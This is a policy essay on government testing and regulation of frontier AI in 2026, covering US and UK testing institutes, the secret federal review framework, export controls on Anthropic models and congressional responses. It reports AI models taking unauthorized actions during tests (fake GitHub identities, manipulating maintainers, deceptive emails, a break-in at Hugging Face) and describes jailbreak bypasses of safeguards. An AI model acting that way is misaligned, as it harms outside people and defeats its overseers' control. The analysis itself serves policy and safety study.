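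Tests can also be too slow. Two interviewees said results are sometimes obsolete by the time evaluators finish, because companies release new models every few months. Government testers have also been modest about their results. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'".

Some interviewees doubted that anyone could define meaningful tests and thresholds except for a very specific use, while others thought it was possible with enough research. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees with the second group. It argues for acting now because regulators need other protections while the tests improve, and will still need them afterward.

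### What regulators would do instead

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes several layers of protection, each of which should catch some failures that the others miss. Three are evaluations of training data, models and specific uses. The others are binding codes of practice, audits of compliance with the law, mandatory disclosure of failures and monitoring after release.

These layers are more independent than the filters on a chatbot, because a hospital can notice wrong prescriptions whether or not a laboratory test predicted them. If tests miss 40% of serious flaws and monitoring misses half of those, 20% escape both. But monitoring usually works only after something has gone wrong, so it offers little protection against a first catastrophe.

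The institute wants governments to legally require companies to give evaluators access to their models, because evaluators can't depend on companies' goodwill. It also wants tests designed for particular uses and for the regulators responsible for them. A medicines regulator, for example, could examine how patients use a medical chatbot instead of relying on the developer's general safety score. If the chatbot did badly, the regulator could use that as grounds to inspect the company's internal data and procedures, even if the result wouldn't count as legal evidence. Clear rules on liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent harm that no regulator had thought to test for.

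Finally, the institute says regulators may need the power to block the release of models that appear unsafe and to withdraw products already in use. A regulator can have grounds for blocking a model even without mandatory pre-release testing, which the institute considers the least viable use of current evaluations. For example, the company may have refused to give inspectors access, or an earlier version may have injured people.

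American regulators have used a similar power without an AI law. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and made it delete the images and models it had built. The commission relied on evidence of what had happened to customers in Rite Aid's stores. That evidence was enough to stop a harmful use, but only after the system had wrongly flagged people as shoplifters.

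### A limit on the argument

One objection to regulating because evidence is missing is that the same reasoning could justify a rule about almost anything, even spreadsheets, since nobody has shown that they won't cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues answer critics who fear a slippery slope by pointing out that process rules don't force anyone to adopt stricter ones. In their view, legislators would go further only if the information persuaded them, and it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses.

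This is a good answer to the fear of later rules, but it doesn't cover the cost of the process rules themselves. The paper says that a rule covering too many companies would make some do unnecessary paperwork, but it calls that cost negligible beside the possible harms from AI. The cost isn't always negligible. In the earlier example of a rule costing $10 million a year and a possible $100 million harm, perfect information was worth at most $2.5 million a year. If 50 developers each spent $100,000 a year on reports, the reports would cost twice as much as they could be worth. With a possible harm of $1 billion, perfect information would be worth $7.5 million a year, because three times out of four it would spare everyone an unnecessary $10 million rule. The same reports could then be worth more than they cost.

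The line between process and substance is also blurry. A duty to build a reliable off switch limits how developers work, so it counts as a process rule under the paper's definition, but it could cost far more than a duty to document whether a switch exists. The lack of an audit can also have the same effect as a ban. One person told the Ada Lovelace Institute about an AI model that never went into use because nobody could carry out a bias audit.

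A more useful limit would depend on what a rule makes a company do and who will use the result. Reporting facts that a company already knows takes little work, and a duty to report them is easy to repeal. Such a duty is worth having if a named official will read the report and could make a different decision because of it. A duty to change or withhold a product places a heavier burden on the company, so imposing it should require evidence of danger.

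### The reply from defenders of evidence-based policy

The academic work that Casper and colleagues criticize most is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They call its proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and note that one of them, a taxonomy of AI risks, arguably existed already. They also point out that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The complaint was fair, and three of the five have since listed such ties in print, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

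Defenders can reply that few of them hold the position the critics attack. The 2024 article applies its high standard only to "highly committal" policies, on the grounds that major legislation based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. It also says that transparency requirements would help researchers analyze risks, calls for incident reporting and suggests a registry of capable models. These measures overlap heavily with the 15 goals.

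The defenders also accept evidence other than observed harm. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. On this view, governments can act before a disaster without lowering their standards if they have good reasons to expect one. The example is less helpful for AI, because physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to make that prediction and AI is less well understood.

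The two sides differ more clearly on whether governments should settle the details before they require disclosure. The 2024 article argues that there is "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in American and European policy, and calls for more rigorous studies of which models to cover. Casper and colleagues would accept a rough threshold for process rules, because the worst result they foresee is unnecessary paperwork for a few companies.

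They overlooked that a threshold can also be too high, as SB 53's is for most of the 2026 Claude models. But a government that had waited for better studies would have received no reports. It makes more sense to start a reporting duty with a low threshold and let an agency change it as reports come in.

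## The case for voluntary testing by government agencies

A reporting duty gives a government only information that developers already have. Supporters of government testing argue that agencies know things about threats that no AI company knows, and that companies will provide their models if testing is voluntary. The United States and Britain both test frontier models by agreement with the developers.

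Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of secret knowledge. A company can't write a good test of whether its model could help someone design one, because the right answers are classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, has those answers, and it began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear knowledge in 2024. In cybersecurity, an intelligence agency knows which methods foreign hackers are using and where its own government's networks are weak. Secrecy also keeps a test useful, because the questions in a public benchmark can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by recalling the answers.

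The argument about cooperation is that companies will admit more to an agency that only gives advice. Suppose engineers discover a week before release that their new model can break into a common type of router. If the agency can refuse the company a license, the company's lawyers will want to approve every word the engineers send, whereas an engineer could simply call an agency that only advises. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, and they have filed about two million reports since 1976. Their example is a good reason to separate the people who collect reports from the people who punish. But pilots also need a license to fly, which suggests that candor can survive alongside strict licensing.

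Fear of slowing a national industry has already changed American policy. According to Just Security, Trump pulled a draft order on AI hours before its signing ceremony in May 2026 because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days and that the version Trump signed in June allows 30. A 90-day wait would use up half the lead of a company six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, while a 30-day wait would use up a sixth.

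However, making a 30-day wait for testing voluntary saves time only if developers shorten or skip it, which means less testing.

### The order of June 2, 2026

After a jump in the hacking abilities of frontier models, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing process. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, and CISA defends civilian ones.

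The agencies first had to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and others. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

A threshold based on a hacking benchmark can cover a model that is good at hacking but was trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. But it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen if that model were mediocre at hacking.

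The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If it is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. A partner might be a bank or an electricity company that needs to fix its systems before hackers get the same model.

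The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to partners, though some accounts treat them as a wait before public release. It doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else does. If a developer gave the government 30 days with the model and then gave its partners another 20, the public would get it 50 days after the government did.

The main purpose of this process is to give defenders a head start. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure among the order's aims. Suppose a new model finds 300 flaws in federal software and the agencies can repair ten a day. They need the full 30 days to repair them all, but each day they get lets them repair ten more. They also don't need a pass mark, because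 they can repair each flaw without deciding whether the model as a whole is acceptably safe. That decision is a problem for required testing, so avoiding it is a real advantage of the American approach.

To coordinate the repairs, the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

The testing section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and developers keep control of their release dates. Lawfare compares the arrangement to a "kick the tires" period that one of its writers had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser.

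But the clause limits only that section of the order, and the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the government's AI records, says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that nobody had ever used this authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

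### Rules that only the companies have read

On August 3, a White House official said the AI framework was finished but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with those three companies as well as Meta, Nvidia and others.

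Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. It covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. One source said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies are supposed to submit models as close to launch as possible. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. A mix of officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

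Models with open weights, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, appear to be exempt. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer for a review by the NSA, and American agencies can test a published model without asking. These reasons don't justify exempting an American company that is about to publish its weights, because a warning could stop publication only in the month before release. Some of these companies also dislike the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

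Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), filed on August 7, sought the framework's complete text and information on who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. The group sued on September 1, after the agencies had produced nothing. Two weeks later it had 132 pages from the White House science office, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out.

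The government refused the rest on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of what the government kept back:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
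|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

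The national security exemption applies only to classified material. Yet when Axios asked about the framework in August, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the official was wrong, someone classified the framework later, or only part of it is classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

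The 28 messages listed in the index show that officials were clearing partners for early access all summer. The government also says it drew the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, so an organization that isn't already a customer of a leading developer may have little chance of getting early access.

The government has a strong case for keeping the benchmark secret, because it could show attackers where to look, and a fair one for keeping customer lists secret. Neither reason applies to the basic rules, because a hacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts, which law authorizes it or how a company can object to the result. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

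The secrecy also affects legislation. GOLD EAGLE depends on a law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and that law was due to expire on September 30. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Congress had to consider extending the legal protection behind a program whose terms it had not seen. An analyst quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says outsiders can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good.

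Protect Democracy contrasts this with the break-in at Hugging Face. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in that other developers could start learning from. But those developers can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

### What the two national testers do

The Commerce Department's testing center works under its own agreements with developers, which predate the order. It signed the first in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major models before and after release. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, counted five developers with agreements by the spring of 2026. In late 2024, the center and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results on biology, hacking and software development.

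The center has also tested models without needing permission, because anyone can download their weights. In September 2025, as CAISI, it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A legislator or purchasing officer can use a result like this because it names the product and gives a rate. The result also suited a government that wanted customers to buy American, which is a reason to want equally frank reports on American models. The center has since drafted guidance on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

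Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the center. The draft that Trump pulled in May had left out the Commerce Department, and the final order says only that the agencies should consult it through NIST, the center's parent body. The US government's most experienced civilian testers therefore have no guaranteed role in its main testing program.

UK AISI is larger, with about eight times the budget. It tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons or hacking, whether they can escape human control, and how strong their safeguards are. It isn't a regulator and can't order a company to hand over a model.

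Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. On average, the latest models completed half of the hacking tasks suited to an apprentice, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's red team found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But finding one took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

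These numbers help legislators decide whether to write a rule about hacking or safeguards, and judge how soon it might be out of date. They are much less useful for enforcement, because an average across many models can't show that one company's product is unsafe. The detailed results go to the developer, which can fix the problem, and to other parts of government. The institute withholds anything that would help an attacker.

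Government testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real projects there and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety filters. Both choices help show a model's full ability, but they make an accident more likely.

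The institute disclosed the episode, said it still didn't fully understand why the models had turned to real targets, and began building network controls and real-time monitoring. Any country that requires testing of models without safeguards will need similar protections, and governments know this partly because the British testers published their mistake.

### Who does the American center answer to?

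The center's newest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

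Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center needs more money, since its $10 million a year would pay for only 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

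The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, but it did not explain why the center stopped publishing.

The evidence of interference is thin. It comes from two anonymous sources, who described a reporting line and did not identify any finding that officials had altered. But if the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether officials have altered its findings. A short public summary of each evaluation, written by the testers and without the sensitive details, would remove much of the suspicion and take little work. The center produced much longer reports in 2024, when it had a smaller role and tested less capable models.

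Congress could also give the center legal independence. Representative Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The draft that preceded her bill would have given the center $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

### Can a developer say no?

Critics of voluntary testing complain that the developers who most need it can refuse. The government answers that the leading companies have joined, and lawyers expect pressure on the rest. The law firm Taft writes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part may become an industry norm, and WilmerHale expects the framework's terms to appear in government contracts. These pressures work on companies that sell to banks and federal agencies but have little effect on others. Because the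 list of participants is secret, those other companies' customers wouldn't know that they had declined.

Other critics complain that the leading companies can't refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Fortune that it was a "de facto licensing regime". Protect Democracy believes that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement in late June to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted. By then, OpenAI had seen its main competitor lose a worldwide product in an afternoon.

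Both complaints can be true, since the arrangement is strict for a few famous companies and optional for everyone else. The second weakens the case for voluntary testing more. Under voluntary testing, engineers are supposed to speak freely because the tester can't punish their company. If a bad result can lead to export controls, the company's lawyers have as much reason to be careful as they would under a licensing law. The company also lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that a decent licensing law would provide. Just Security's article praises the order for building a government benchmark of dangerous hacking ability and argues that the obvious next step is to make the review binding.

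The administration has started to move in that direction. On October 9, its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### Britain loses its access and gets it back

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners and, when asked why, said, "Because they're American companies".

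Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, announcing that only some American organizations could use it. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. After a public release, the institute can still test the version any customer can buy, but it has missed the chance to look for flaws before criminals can.

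The American government had a respectable reason, since a government that learns of security holes in its own networks will want to repair them before more people can find them, even people in an allied country. But if the American review takes the full 30 days and the company wants to launch on day 31, British testers get no time unless the company agrees to wait. The arrangement also loses a second opinion, which might have caught a danger that the American team missed.

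The US government reversed its decision within three weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the US restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither government announced a rule that would prevent another interruption. Two days after the news, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

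Britain had no legal right to access the models, so it could only ask. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model sold in Europe and fine a company that refuses. Its staff know less about hacking than the NSA does, but an American official would find it much harder to tell a company to ignore the office.

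## Which findings have changed policy

These proposals all assume that officials will act on what tests find. Sometimes they do, but they can also ignore a finding or use it to justify a decision they had already made. The best public evidence that a finding influenced policy is an official document that cites it. This evidence is imperfect, because officials can cite a result that changed nobody's mind or act on a secret one without mentioning it.

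### Two audits from before chatbots

American Airlines began using a computer program to manage bookings in the 1960s, and by the early 1980s travel agents were using it to book other airlines' flights too. An audit found that the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president didn't deny this to congressional investigators and called this ranking "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

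In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, banned airline-owned booking systems from ranking flights by carrier. The rules lasted until 2004, by which time the airlines had sold their systems and travelers were booking online. Conditions for a rule were unusually good. Anyone could see the bias by searching for a flight, an airline that owned one of the systems admitted it, rival airlines were losing customers, and an agency already had the power to act.

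The 2016 audit of COMPAS was harder to act on. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some judges consult it at sentencing. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people as higher risk, but only 23% of white people. The California committee cites ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after accounting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. That figure applies only to COMPAS's separate score for violent crime.

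Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Of those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A program catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, so its flags are equally reliable for both. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false-alarm rate of 40%. In the second it flags 300 people, including 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, a rate of 17%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova later proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't have equally reliable flags, equal catch rates and equal false-alarm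 rates across them.

In July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges keep using COMPAS but said that a score must not determine a sentence. It also required a written warning that some studies had questioned whether the program treated minority defendants fairly. The audit changed the decision only a little. It could show how the program's errors were distributed across racial groups, but someone with legal authority still had to choose which kind of fairness the law should require, and the court did not make that choice.

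### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute soon published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that they estimate would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the job, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

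Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that it didn't know whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited these results within days. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated April 15, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They added that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. They asked every company to discuss cyber risk at board level and get a basic security certificate.

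Ofcom, the British communications regulator, followed on April 21 with *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), which linked to the evaluation and told operators of essential services to assess and reduce the risks from frontier models, in line with their existing legal duties. Black described Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Ministers and a regulator could describe the same tests so differently because no rule defined what the scores meant.

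These letters are the clearest examples from 2026 of officials acting openly on a measured result. But neither created a new duty, and their advice was much the same as advice on defending against ordinary hackers.

The link to American policy is harder to establish. President Trump's order of June 2 set up voluntary government testing of models with advanced hacking abilities, but the text published by the White House mentions no specific model or test result, referring only to "new national security considerations".

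Other evidence suggests that Mythos mattered a great deal. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting after Anthropic previewed the model. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said the administration was considering an order that would let companies release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". MeriTalk reported that the process would probably apply to Mythos first. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) calls Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the catalyst for the executive order.

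But officials had started work before Anthropic announced Mythos, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) likewise reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up existing efforts. The model probably made the order come sooner and focus more on hacking, but the evidence doesn't show that the order depended on it.

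Politics then determined how strong the order would be. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation of the May 21 signing ceremony partly to a phone call from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. That morning, Sacks told the president that the industry feared voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory tests. Trump signed the order 12 days after the canceled ceremony, with a shorter review period, although the evidence about Mythos was essentially unchanged.

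Independent analysis supports the alarm, but the evidence is weaker for finding new flaws than for exploiting known ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. As for new flaws, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded in May was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor flaw.

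### How the government limited three models

The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a red-team finding by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from a cheaper model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more serious account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

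The government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government gave one reported bypass more weight than all the testing done before release. The company says that American and British government testers, private firms and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

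The finding was not the only reason for the controls. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response and that talks with the company had damaged trust. Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions a reported concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

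Sources told Fox Business that the release was meant to be the first test of the June order. But the Brennan Center points out that the Commerce Department acted before the order's classified testing process could have been ready.

The government lifted the limits in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

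By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, the new filter alone doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to new models, assign staff to joint research and quickly share information about serious jailbreaks.

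It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a score would have given the Commerce Department a basis for its decision that others could check.

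OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had no comparable public finding against it. On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted the company to release the model only to government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The offices cited security concerns and were still building their framework for testing new models.

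In its published description of GPT-5.6, OpenAI confirms that it began with a limited preview at the government's request. It released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview started. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration. Government testers may have found real problems that OpenAI then fixed, or the release may have been delayed while officials worked out their procedures. Nobody outside can tell which without a published result.

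### Break-ins during tests

Disclosures in July and August 2026 revealed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American testing center in 2023, cites all three cases in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) to argue for public safety benchmarks. Most official responses have focused on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

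The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill most closely associated with the incident, was written before anyone outside the two companies knew about the intrusion. It would require large developers to be able to limit or shut down powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) dates the draft to July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the bill on July 23, they cited the incident and said that the danger of frontier models "is no longer theoretical", according to the announcement quoted by CFO Dive.

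The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has a similar history. Its six sponsors proposed independent security audits days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news story posted by Representative Lieu's office, but two of them had already released the draft it grew out of in June. For both bills, the idea predated the break-in, which gave supporters a vivid argument and probably drew more attention to the proposals.

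The Stop Rogue AI Act is more plausibly a response. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on September 3, and it would have NIST write standards and guidance on securing AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) links the bill directly to the incidents and says Washington had been slow to react.

State officials moved faster because they could use existing laws. In a letter dated August 3 and published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records of the incident and of any earlier ones, and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing.

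They also told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. This was a reasonable demand after an accident, but developers learn from tests like these that a model can hack, so a long halt would leave the company, its customers and the government knowing less about the next model.

Members of Congress mostly asked for information. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Representative Casar's office (2026) sent a letter asking OpenAI to release its logs by August 24. The company replied a week late and without the logs, and Casar's office called the answer insufficient in a second letter.

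In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter citing OpenAI's disclosures and outside audits of the incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and called the company's handling of the test "reckless".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power than a member of Congress writing a letter. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on September 30 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of incidents they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but a subpoena is legally binding, unlike a request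 for voluntary testing.

In October, the White House task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which was the closest thing to a new federal rule. This requirement fits the summer's events well and would close part of the gap in California's reporting law that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

Even so, some of the most serious negotiations in Congress were prompted largely by a researcher's resignation and warning rather than by a test result or an incident. According to sources cited by IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill in September largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned. He warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction.

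### What happened to the DeepSeek scores

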